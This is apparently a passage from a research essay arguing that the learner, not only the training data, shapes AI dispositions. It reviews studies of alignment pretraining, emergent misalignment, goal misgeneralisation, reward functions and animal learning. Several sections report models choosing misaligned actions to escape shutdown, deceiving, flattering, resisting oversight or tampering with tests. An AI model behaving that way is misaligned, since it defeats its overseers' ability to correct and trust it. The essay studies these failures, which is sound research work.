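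Brains are a more demanding test, because a brain differs from a language model far more than two language models differ from each other. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies and concluded that they support the hypothesis overall. In several, larger models predicted brain activity better. But when Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of size shrank or even reversed. Gröger and colleagues found much the same problem with width.

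Even strong convergence would be better evidence for the knowledge thesis than for the disposition thesis, because two models can both represent lies as close to deceptions while only one of them tells lies. Many of the models that Huh and colleagues compared had also learned from different data. If their representations converge anyway, this suggests that capable networks find the same structure in many datasets, which gives developers little reason to think they can steer a network by choosing among those datasets.

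### Changing what a model reads about AI

To test how data affect a model's dispositions, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four language models from scratch on text that differed in what it contained about AI, and measured their behaviour. They suspected that a model trained on many accounts of treacherous AI will behave treacherously when someone tells it that it is an AI assistant.

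Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and higher-quality material. The baseline model received this text unfiltered. For the filtered model, the researchers blocked documents that mentioned AI or hostile non-human intelligences such as HAL 9000. The filter removed 9.3 percent of the documents in the first stage and 7.9 percent in the second, and the researchers replaced them with repeats of other documents.

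The other two models received the unfiltered text plus about 1 percent synthetic documents: 5 billion tokens in the first stage and 500 million in the second. These included invented news articles, research papers and science fiction. For one model, the documents described AI systems that chose a harmful action in a high-stakes situation. For the other, they described AI systems that chose the right action and explained why they had avoided the alternative.

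The test had 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered the AI an advantage, such as more resources or escape from shutdown. The researchers drew 2,671 of the questions from articles and similar sources, and wrote synthetic documents to match them. They drew the other 1,503 from textbooks and wrote no matching documents for those.

| Model | Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
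|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misalignment upsampled | Ordinary amount plus about 1% on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Alignment upsampled | Ordinary amount plus about 1% on aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop to 9 percent is large, and the drop to 6 percent on the textbook questions shows that the model learned more than the answers to particular scenarios. Adding good examples also worked much better than removing bad ones. The evidence that stories about bad AI cause harm is weaker. The rise from 45 to 51 percent didn't carry over to the textbook questions, and it could partly reflect more random choices, since a model that picked at random would score 50 percent. The filtered model's lower scores are better evidence that these stories cause harm.

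Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers, including safety examples. The effect of the earlier training persisted. With an added instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on text about aligned AI. The good examples did not have to come early in base training. After the same further training, a model that received them throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 percent of the time, compared with 15.2 percent for one that received them only in the last 1 percent of base training. Changing the base training data lowered average performance on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

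The model that had read about misaligned AI started out worse than the unfiltered model on the article questions but did better after the same further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target. A model's weights at the start of further training are part of the learner at that stage, so this is also a case where the same content affected different learners differently.

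This study is the best evidence here that data can change dispositions, but it can't show that data outweigh the learner, because all four models had the same architecture, size and learning rule. It measured one reaction norm and had no second to compare it with. The researchers ran each condition only once, and their further training left out the reinforcement learning that leading developers now use. Training on text about aligned AI also failed to protect models from emergent misalignment, in which training on examples with one narrow flaw leads to broad bad behaviour.

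### Forecasting misbehaviour from the data

If data largely determine dispositions, someone who reads a dataset should be able to predict what it will do to a model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with 17 language models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, including flattery, deception and resistance to oversight. Some datasets contained deliberate flaws, such as medical answers with invented statistics. Others contained sound factual answers or ordinary conversations, sometimes with flawed examples mixed in.

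For each kind of failure, a model answered 200 multiple-choice questions 20 times each, before and after fine-tuning. One of the four answers to each question was misaligned. The researchers counted a failure as having emerged if the model chose misaligned answers significantly more often after fine-tuning, and the increase was larger than harmless fine-tuning usually caused in that model. Before the fine-tuning, a forecaster had to estimate the probability that the failure would emerge.

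The most successful forecaster used an AI system to rate how coherently the dataset encouraged a given failure and how broadly it encouraged bad behaviour. A simple statistical model combined these ratings with how common the failure was in other training runs and how often the target model chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning. The researchers tested the forecaster on the five most capable models, with datasets it had not seen in training.

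The forecasts were scored by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen case in which the failure emerged received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The test had 95 cases of emergence and 331 others, which makes 31,445 pairs. The forecaster's AUROC of 0.801 means it ranked about 25,200 pairs correctly. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the AI models that were simply given the information and asked for a forecast, scored 0.653, or about 20,500 pairs.

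Reading the data clearly helped, since the score fell to 0.736 when Chen and colleagues removed the two ratings of the dataset. Forecasts by leading AI models also improved, from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, when those models could see what the same data had done to weaker models. This indicates that datasets had fairly similar effects on different models, which supports separability.

The forecaster is much less informative about how learners differ. Its only information about the target model was the model's rate of misaligned answers before fine-tuning, and the researchers describe the forecaster as "mostly a dataset-level hazard estimator". In their analysis of the 12 weaker models, the kind of failure accounted for 8 percent of the variation in outcomes, the dataset for 33 percent and the model for 19 percent. The remaining 40 percent came from the interaction between model and dataset, together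 with noise in the labels.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the dataset matters more than the model or the kind of failure, and it does explain more of the variance than any other single factor. But a larger share, 40 percent, may reflect how particular models respond to particular datasets. That figure is an upper limit on the interaction because it also includes noise. Like all variance shares, these would change with a different mix of models and data. The outcome measure also removes some of the model's influence in advance, because it compares each model with its own starting point and usual drift. A model that gave many misaligned answers before fine-tuning and just as many afterwards would count as unaffected.

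The models were also similar. All 17 were language models that had already been trained extensively on human text, and none had an unusual reward function or a radically different way of learning. They were fine-tuned to imitate 1,000 examples, so the results don't cover pretraining or reinforcement learning.

Multiple-choice answers are also an imperfect guide to behaviour. The researchers used their forecasts to remove 244 suspect conversations from a set of 1,000 ordinary ones, and models trained on the rest gave fewer misaligned answers than models trained on the full set. They then had another AI system hold conversations of up to 30 turns with versions of GPT-4.1 and rate how concerning their behaviour was from 1 to 10. The average rating was 2.91 for versions trained on the filtered data and 2.95 for those trained on the full set, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

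As a control in the filtering experiment, the researchers also removed 244 conversations at random. In the small model Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuning on the carefully filtered data raised the rate of misaligned answers by 0.9 percentage points on average, compared with 4.1 points for the randomly reduced data. In GPT-4.1, the carefully filtered data produced the larger rise, 1.2 points compared with 0.7. That gap may be too small to matter for behaviour, but a second round of filtering gave the same order, and Chen and colleagues have no tested explanation for the reversal.

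## What the learner adds when the data leave a choice

Any finite set of examples fits many rules that agree on those examples and disagree elsewhere, as with the flagged scans that all came from one hospital. This challenges Premise 1 of the argument for separability, that the data determine which behaviour a system learns. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it learn one rule rather than another that fits the data equally well. In a neural network, this bias can come from the architecture, the learning rule or the starting weights.

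### Why every learner needs a bias

A learner with no bias, meaning one that adds nothing of its own to the data, cannot learn anything beyond the examples it is given. Suppose there are four scans, each either healthy or diseased, which can be labelled in 2⁴ = 16 ways. The learner treats all 16 labellings as equally likely. Once it has been given the correct labels for three scans, two labellings remain, one with the fourth scan healthy and one with it diseased. These are still equally likely, so the first three labels have provided no information about the fourth.

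*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) gives the general version. With n possible inputs and k possible labels, there are kⁿ possible rules, and kⁿ⁻ᵐ of them still fit after m examples. Exactly one in k of those remaining rules gives any particular label to an unseen input, so each label still has a probability of 1/k, however many other inputs the learner has seen.

The no-free-lunch theorem extends this result to learners that have preferences. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes Wolpert's 1996 version for learning from labelled examples, in which every learner is right about unseen inputs 50 percent of the time on average across all possible two-label problems. A learner that predicts patterns will continue does well on some problems and equally badly on those where the patterns break. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) pictures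 this as a fixed area under a curve, so a general-purpose learner can spread its success over many kinds of problem but cannot increase the total.

The theorem relies on a uniform average over all possible labellings, nearly all of which are patternless. At most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of the strings of n binary digits can be compressed by k digits or more. If a rule's labels for 100 inputs form a string of 100 digits, at most about one such string in 500,000 has a description of 80 digits or fewer. Real problems have much more structure than a typical labelling. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls the uniform assumption absurd for real situations, and argues that a learner which picks the simplest theory consistent with its data will succeed if the world tends to be structured.

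This objection is right, so the theorem alone doesn't refute premise 1. A learner that generalises well must have a bias that suits its problems, but if all practical learners had the same bias, developers could ignore it, because the same data would lead every learner to the same rule. Premise 1 therefore depends on whether practical learners differ in their biases. Developers also need to know whether those biases favour the behaviour they want.

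### How evidence changes a preference

Bayes' rule shows how a learner's initial preference should combine with evidence. For two competing rules, it says:

`odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio`

Suppose an agent is learning a video game in which the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. It starts with odds of 1 to 4 for "go to the coin" against "go right", or a 20 percent probability for the coin rule. Each training level multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the first rule is correct divided by its probability if the second is correct. The two rules require the same moves and earn the same reward in every training level, so the ratio is 1 and the odds are still 1 to 4 after 100,000 levels.

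Suppose the trainer adds one level with the coin in the middle, and the agent happens to touch the coin and receives the reward there. If this outcome is 20 times as likely under "go to the coin" as under "go right", the odds for the coin rule become 20 to 4, or 5 to 1, which is a probability of about 83 percent.

Data can therefore override a bias, but only if they distinguish between the rules, which is why one level could override it when 100,000 others could not. But if a learner can't represent a rule, its odds for that rule are zero and no evidence will change them. Neural networks don't normally calculate such odds during training, so the prior odds are best understood as a summary of how readily training produces one rule or the other.

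### The agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes nearly this experiment. The work is old and its networks were tiny by current standards, but it remains the clearest example. The agent played CoinRun, a game in which a character starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only by reaching a coin, which is worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

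The agent could still jump over obstacles and dodge enemies. Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation keeps its abilities but pursues a different goal from the one it was trained to pursue. They tested a formal definition in a simple grid world by comparing how probable a path was for an agent pursuing some goal with how probable it was for a mixture of aimless policies. The probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that went to where its target used to be and 0.07 for one that got stuck when its starting position changed.

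The reward function in CoinRun correctly rewarded only collecting the coin, but the training levels left a choice between two goals, and the learner learned the wrong one. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of the same problem, an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin in 59.13 percent of test levels. A program that simply cycled through three rightward moves collected it in 55.50 percent, so the agent probably collected most of its coins by accident.

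People can't always predict which way a bias will go. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Nothing in training had shown whether colour or shape mattered, and someone checking the training mazes would have found nothing wrong.

The CoinRun agent also had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was coming. Both learned from the same experience. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic gave the highest value to being at the wall, but the actor ran straight through all 114 times it got there. This is a small example of how learners with different jobs in training can learn different things from identical data.

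However, the agents behaved consistently across repeated training runs. The coin experiment therefore shows that the data allowed more than one behaviour, but not how often learners differ in which one they learn.

### One hundred copies of one model

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, looked for such disagreement among nearly identical learners. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and saw the same examples, differing only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small output layer.

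On new sentences of the familiar kind, all 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and any two gave the same answer 93.1 percent of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested for a shortcut, the assumption that one sentence follows from another if all its words appear in the other. "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model using the shortcut would answer that it does. On examples like this, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent and averaged 19 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

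Auditing the data could not have predicted which copies would do well, because the data were the same for all of them. The usual test could not have predicted it either, because the copies scored almost the same. The result also matters for the knowledge thesis because it concerns whether a model can handle simple grammar. So content doesn't fully determine what a system can do either, at least on unfamiliar cases.

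Other studies from the period found smaller effects of the same kind. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) summarises work in which changing the fine-tuning seed altered about 8 percent of a model's answers on the task McCoy and colleagues used. It also summarises work in which models pretrained with different seeds diverged more on unfamiliar material. McCoy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 100 copies of each of six types of network, trained on artificial data that fitted two generalisations. In some types, every copy learned the same generalisation, while in others, some copies strongly favoured one and some strongly favoured the other.

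### Emergent misalignment

The more recent version of this problem concerns how language models behave towards people. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that 20 percent of the answers were misaligned on one set of eight questions, and 6 percent on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how common the behaviour was, because Betley and colleagues had picked the eight questions for their interesting results.

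Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, changing only the examples' framing to present it as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. This is good evidence that data matter, since a cue about why someone wanted the code changed what the model learned from it. But the original examples did not show how to answer questions on other subjects. They fitted both "write insecure code" and "behave badly in general", and the model's behaviour moved some way towards the second rule.

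Training material doesn't have to look harmful to cause emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which researchers produced it with bad advice, with rewards for cheating on harmless tasks, and even with answers expressing unusual aesthetic tastes. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used real answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too.

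Models differ a great deal in how they respond to the insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on it with two random seeds each, and compared each model with a copy trained on secure code. Two very large models scored significantly lower on alignment than their controls on both seeds, three did so on one seed only, and the other seven on neither. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost 3.06 and 4.42 points on a ten-point alignment scale. Llama-3.1-70B lost 0.99 points on one seed and 2.06 on the other, and only the second loss was statistically significant. The differences between models are much clearer than any effect of the seed. With two seeds per model, the evidence that the seed matters is weak, because a significant result and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other.

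Schreiber and Goldstein also changed the learner while keeping the data fixed. They retrained GPT-4o on the insecure code with the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, cut to 3 percent of its original value. The model kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the coding task, while its misalignment fell by 76.5 percent. The same content therefore produced nearly the same competence but very different dispositions. Because the learning rate is part of the learner, this is a direct counterexample to the disposition thesis, though it comes from a single model.

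### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One explanation is that the broad lesson is easier to learn. Soligo and colleagues (2026) compared a solution that makes a model misaligned in general with one that confines the bad behaviour to the training topic. Zhang and colleagues report that the general solution was much easier to reach, judged by its efficiency and stability. This makes intuitive sense, because "give harmful advice" is a simpler rule than "give harmful advice about money and good advice about everything else". A system needs a preference for simple rules in order to learn, but that preference can also lead it to the worse rule.

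Zhang and colleagues tried to push a model towards a narrower solution by changing how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice. They looked for runs that fitted the training data at least as well as another run but were better aligned. On their larger sets of questions, the biggest advantage in alignment was only 2 to 5 points out of 100. In general, the better a model fitted the bad data, the more misaligned it became. Schreiber and Goldstein, by contrast, found that their models had acquired 93 percent of the coding skill on average before misalignment appeared, so stopping early could often prevent it. The two findings may be compatible, since training error can keep falling after a skill has levelled off.

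Zhang and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity as it read each question before fine-tuning, and used this to predict how well aligned its answers to that question would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores between questions (measured by R²). Something in the original model therefore helps to determine where the bad behaviour will appear. It isn't the only influence, because different narrow datasets produced different patterns of scores in the same model. These tests used only one family of models.

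Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a simpler predictor, the distance between each question and the centre of the training data in the model's internal representation before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the centre tended to get more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect inverse ranking). This figure is somewhat inflated because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 questions and the best-performing layer of each network. The result is evidence that misalignment depends on the data, as Li and colleagues argue, but the distances come from the model's own representation, so the learner also helps to determine which new questions count as similar to the data.

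Li and colleagues then changed the format of datasets without changing their content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code that contained the same advice. Misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a similar effect when they tried to undo misalignment. About 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to be enough, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the rapid recovery largely disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. They studied only one model, but a person vetting financial advice would be unlikely to check whether the safe answers were longer than the risky ones.

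Researchers disagree about what the model learns. On one account, fine-tuning strengthens a bad character, or persona, that the model already contains. Nadaf looked for this persona in a model with 14 billion weights by giving it identical text attributed to either a reckless or a cautious speaker, and treating the difference in its internal activity as the persona component. Removing this component throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random component of the same size made no difference. Adding the component to the model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4 percent misaligned answers. However, removing the component also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that the persona explains only the spread of misalignment beyond that behaviour.

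Li and colleagues reject the persona account. Models instructed to be evil didn't show the same relationship between distance and harmfulness, which suggests that fine-tuning does something different from switching on a general evil character. They also tried to correct a model trained on bad medical advice by removing a "misalignment direction" taken from a model trained on insecure code. Misaligned answers rose from 4.48 to 15.28 percent, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced them to 1.30 percent.

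Domingues and colleagues regard the question as open, because each explanation is based on a different combination of code, data and models. They tested eight models on 13 datasets using one procedure, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, flattery and discrimination. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could have quite different profiles. But they used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so some of these differences may be random variation of the kind McCoy and colleagues found.

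Which explanation is right matters less for premise 1, because in each experiment part of the cause was what the model was like before training on the bad data. Which dataset is better may even depend on the model. In GPT-4o, the security-course version of the insecure code was much safer than the original. But when Nadaf trained the 14-billion-weight model on both versions, the original produced 1.8 to 5.2 percent misaligned answers and the security-course version 4.5 to 8.0 percent. The ranges overlap and the two studies used different judges, so this reversal needs replication before anyone relies on it.

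### Does bias fade with more data?

A defender of premise 1 can reply that these failures come from narrow data, and that broader data would remove them. The coin experiments support this reply. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, their agent became much better at pursuing it, and doing so in more levels helped further. McCoy and colleagues likewise suggested training on a wider range of sentences. They also suggested using models with stronger inductive biases, which would mean changing the learner.

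However, the wrong kind of variety doesn't help. The CoinRun levels already differed in layout, obstacles and enemies, but the coin's position never changed, so the agent learned how to play well but not what to aim for. In one of the mazes, Langosco and colleagues placed the goal at random within a region in the upper right corner. Location no longer predicted the goal perfectly, but the agent kept relying on it until the region was quite large.

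To add the right examples, trainers have to know which rules they need to tell apart. That was easy with the coin, because the researchers designed the ambiguity themselves. In a large dataset, many features may vary together without anyone noticing. Thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations, so even a careful trainer will leave most out.

The result that most favours the reply comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study that repeated the coin experiment. Agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 percent of each level went on to find coins anywhere, although they had never seen one in the other 80 percent. But the training levels also fitted the rule "go to the coin if it is in the last fifth of the level, and otherwise go right". The broader data had eliminated plain "go right", but not this rule. The agents evidently preferred "go to the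 coin" because of a bias towards simpler rules, and the simpler rule happened to be the intended one.

Some gaps can't be filled before a system is released. The rules "flag doubtful shadows" and "flag doubtful shadows until 2030" both fit every scan that anyone can collect today, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for any dataset of existing scans. A sensible learner will strongly prefer the first rule, and its developers are relying on that preference whether or not they have thought about it.

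## Reward and innate drives

An inductive bias affects which lesson a learner draws from its examples. What the learner finds rewarding may then affect whether it acts on that lesson. This would contradict premise 2 of the argument for separability, which is that a lesson needs no special drives in the learner.

### The detached lever

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, attacked this idea in *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008). The title comes from a science-fiction story about an alien ship that can pass straight through asteroids. A human captain finds the lever that controls this power, pries it off and carries it back to his own ship, which can then do the same. Yudkowsky thought that people who propose raising an AI in a loving family make the captain's mistake, because they copy the control and leave the machinery behind. His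 argument has roughly five steps:

1. Loving parents make a child kind only because the child's brain contains machinery that responds to love in that way.
2. This machinery is more complicated than kindness alone would be. An animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs everything required to grow fur, plus a way to sense cold and a connection between the two.
3. People overlook the machinery because it is hidden and much the same in every child, while upbringing is visible and varies.
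4. An AI has such machinery only if its designers provide it.
5. The same upbringing may therefore do nothing for an AI.

In support of the first step, Yudkowsky suggested trying to raise a fish as a Mormon. He also noted that children who grow up hearing a jumble of half-formed languages end up speaking a new one with a proper grammar, which they couldn't do if they simply copied what they heard. The third step resembles Lewontin's point about variance, that machinery every child shares explains none of the differences between children, even if no child could become kind without it.

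Yudkowsky's extreme case is an AI that wants only to maximise the number of paperclips and would still want that after being raised by loving parents. On a norm-of-reaction graph with quality of upbringing on the horizontal axis, the AI's line would be flat, while a human child's would slope.

The second and fourth steps are weaker. A general rule can be simpler than a specific one. For example, a program that multiplies any two numbers is shorter than one that multiplies every pair except 6 and 13. "Do as the people around you do" might be simpler than a full specification of kindness. Yudkowsky also imagined programmers writing an AI's emotional responses line by line, but most of a system's responses now come from training. Training could also produce the necessary machinery, though this doesn't establish which training would.

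When the economist Robin Hanson asked whether a "grown" AI would depend on the environment that raised it, Yudkowsky agreed that it would, but only in the way its programmers had made the young AI depend on it. His claim is that the AI's design and its upbringing interact, which is enough to cast doubt on premise 2.

### Drives plus experience

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of AI that resembles the brain, accepts Yudkowsky's argument and has tried to say what a working recipe would need:

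`appropriate innate social drives + appropriate life experience → AI with prosocial goals`

Byrnes uses "drives" to mean circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem that make certain events rewarding. A person's concept of altruism is not a drive in this sense; the rest of the brain learns it.

Byrnes calls the formula oversimplified, and the plus sign is its most misleading part. As Byrnes points out, a rock raised in a loving family doesn't acquire human values, yet if the effects of drives and experience simply added, a good upbringing would move any learner part of the way towards them. Multiplying the two is closer to what happens. Suppose we score drives and experience from 0 to 1. Improving experience from 0.5 to 1 raises the product by 0.4 if the learner's drives score 0.8, but by only 0.05 if they score 0.1.

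Byrnes uses AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, to show how much the reward function matters. In chess, its reward was +1 for giving checkmate, −1 for being checkmated and 0 for a draw. Training with this simple rule produced an intricate sense of which positions are good. Byrnes argues that training the same network with the signs reversed would produce a player with superhuman skill at losing. He guesses that the human reward function would take dozens to hundreds of lines of code, while an adult's preferences contain at least millions of bits. He thinks a newborn with a different reward function would likewise grow into an adult with wildly different preferences.

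The AlphaZero thought experiment changes more than the reward. AlphaZero learns from its own games, so a version that was trying to lose would soon be playing, and learning from, different games. A cleaner comparison would give both versions the same million recorded games. Suppose White reached a certain position in many of them, then won 70 percent of those games, drew 10 percent and lost 20 percent. The position's average reward for White is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5, or −0.5 with the signs reversed. The sign flips in the same way at every position, so each version learns to seek what the other avoids. Yet both could learn the same facts about which positions lead to a win. This fits the knowledge thesis but not the disposition thesis.

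In an online exchange with Byrnes, one critic accepted that reversing the reward would reverse the preferences, but thought this case was unrepresentative. The critic argued that if the human reward function is as simple as Byrnes believes, many other simple functions would probably lead to good values too, so designers wouldn't need to copy the human one. Byrnes asked for an example of such a function, and the critic left that to others. Simplicity is a weak reason for optimism here, since reversing the reward takes only a minus sign, about the smallest change anyone can make to a program. Less drastic changes might do less harm, but nobody can yet test this for human values because the human reward function is unknown.

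Byrnes thinks experience matters, since people from very different cultures have different ideas of a good life. He expects raising an AI in a loving family would probably work if the AI already had suitable drives, but doubts it would be practical. If an AI learned 1,000 times faster than a person, it could go through 20 years of experience in about a week. But if its upbringing required 5,000 hours of live conversation with people, the conversation alone would take 30 weeks, and less careful competitors would finish first. He suggests the AI might learn much of what it needs by watching people in sped-up videos.

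### Does reward belong to the learner or the content?

In the comparison with recorded games, both versions of AlphaZero train on the same moves but receive opposite scores. The reward function is part of the learner, but each score it produces counts as content, so it isn't obvious whether the two versions have received the same content.

If "content" means only the games, the two learners acquired opposite aims from the same content, and the disposition thesis is false. If it means the games together with their scores, the content differed, and the example does not refute the thesis. No similar example could refute it under this second definition, because a reward function of this kind affects learning only through the scores it gives.

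But saving the thesis this way makes it much less useful, because the same games would count as new content under every new reward function, and someone would have to vet them again. Premise 2 would also become nearly trivial, since it would be true only because we count the drives as data.

Which definition makes more sense depends on where the scores come from. When human raters write a score beside each answer, developers can inspect and edit the scores like any other data. Parents control much of what happens to a child, but they can't edit how the child responds to sugar or pain. Many AI systems fall between these two cases. Their developers collect people's ratings, train a second model to predict them, and use that model to score the first model's answers. The ratings are content for the second model, which then becomes part of the reward function for the first.

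Checking the scores may not reveal a bad reward function either. Of the two rules described earlier for the coding model, only one penalised tampering with tests. The two rules give identical scores until the model first tampers, and by then the checked scores may be out of date.

### Which lessons animals can learn

Psychologists once held a view of animals that resembles premise 2. The behaviourist John B. Watson claimed that, given a dozen healthy infants and full control of their surroundings, he could train any one of them to become a doctor, lawyer, artist or thief, regardless of talent or ancestry. He admitted that he was going beyond his facts. In the laboratory, many behaviourists assumed equipotentiality, meaning that an animal can learn to connect any cue with any outcome about equally well. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015) describes the broader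 theory behind this assumption, which held that the laws of learning are universal and that researchers could therefore discover them by studying rats pressing levers or pigeons pecking keys.

The best-known evidence against equipotentiality began when John Garcia and his colleagues noticed that rats drank less in the radiation chamber, where the water came from plastic bottles, than in their home cages, where it came from glass. The difference in taste turned out to matter. Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, gave rats sweetened water from a spout that set off a light and a noise whenever they licked it. They made some of the rats ill afterwards, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. When they tested the taste separately from the light and noise, the rats that had been ill mainly avoided the sweet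 taste, while the shocked rats mainly avoided the light and noise.

This reversal rules out the simplest explanations. If tastes were just easier to notice, both groups would have avoided the taste more, and if illness were just a stronger punishment, it would have produced more avoidance of both cues. Garcia (1981) recalled that several journals rejected the paper, with some reviewers complaining of too many treatments and others of too few. *Cues* (Garcia, McGowan and colleagues, 1968) reports the same pattern with the size and flavour of food pellets. Illness put the rats off the flavour but not the size, and shock did the opposite.

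Neither experiment had control groups, so shock might simply have made the rats wary of lights and noises for a while, and illness might have made them wary of tastes, without the rats learning any connection. Domjan reports that he and Van Miller found such effects, but that they soon wear off. The two then gave all their conditioned rats both a shock and an illness, on different days, and paired the cue with only one of them. After a single pairing, the rats almost completely avoided a light paired with shock or a taste paired with illness, but showed no sign of having learned the other two combinations. Domjan and Gemberling found a similar pattern in one-day-old pups, using the feel of cardboard instead of a light because the pups' eyes were still closed. Experience after birth therefore can't explain much of the pattern.

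Domjan counts fewer than a dozen papers on the full effect. Under other conditions, rats can learn to avoid a taste when it is paired with shock, so although equipotentiality is false, the limits on what a rat can learn aren't absolute.

These experiments vary the cue and the punishment but not the kind of learner. To show that what is learned also depends on the learner, researchers need to give different animals the same experience. Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues did this in 1971, when they gave rats and quail water that was both blue and sour and then made them ill. The rats later avoided sour water but not blue water. The quail avoided both, and avoided the blue water more strongly. The two species had therefore learned different things from the same experience. However, they differed in which cue they associated with illness, which is closer to a difference in inductive bias than in drives.

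Keller and Marian Breland, two former students of the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, trained animals for shows and advertisements, and described their failures in *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961). They used food to teach raccoons and pigs to pick up large coins and put them in a bank. The animals learned this at first, but later the raccoons began to rub the coins together and the pigs to push them around with their snouts, even though this delayed the food. According to a psychology textbook from Macmillan, both habits come from how the animals naturally get food, since pigs root for it and raccoons wash it. More than half of the chickens that the Brelands trained to stand on a platform began to scratch at it, so the Brelands presented them as dancing chickens.

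In these cases, the behaviour got worse with practice, whereas we would expect it to improve if training gradually replaced the animal's innate drives. The Brelands' reports are weaker evidence than the rat experiments, though, because they describe problems in a business rather than controlled comparisons.

### Raising one species like another

A more direct test of the detached lever argument is to give another species a human upbringing. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in Gua, a chimpanzee less than eight months old, and raised her alongside their infant son Donald for nine months. They treated the two as similarly as they could. Gua learned to walk upright more often, eat with a spoon and obey spoken requests. At first she was ahead of Donald on several tasks. She never learned to speak, and Donald began to imitate her food calls.

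Gua's progress shows that a chimpanzee can learn a good deal in a human home. Her failure to learn to speak is weak evidence about drives, because chimpanzees also differ from children in their vocal tracts and vocal control. The experiment also involved only one chimpanzee and one child.

Wolves and dogs make a better comparison, because they are closely related and researchers can raise many of each. Hannah Salomons and colleagues (2021) compared 37 wolf puppies with 44 dog puppies. The dogs approached people more readily, made more eye contact and were better at following a pointing finger, even though the wolves had been raised by hand with almost constant human company and the dogs had lived mostly with their mothers and littermates. The two groups did about equally well on tests of memory and self-control, so the dogs weren't simply better learners. These results are hard to reconcile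 with the idea that upbringing alone sets an animal's attitude to people.

Upbringing can still have a large effect on wolves, whereas training would have none on the behaviour of Yudkowsky's paperclip maximiser. Christina Hansen Wheat and colleagues (2022) found that hand-raised wolves, much like dogs, were more affectionate towards a familiar person than towards a stranger. However, wolves differ from dogs in many genes, and the experiments can't separate the effect of reward from the effects of attention, fear or speed of development.

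### Complex values from simple rewards

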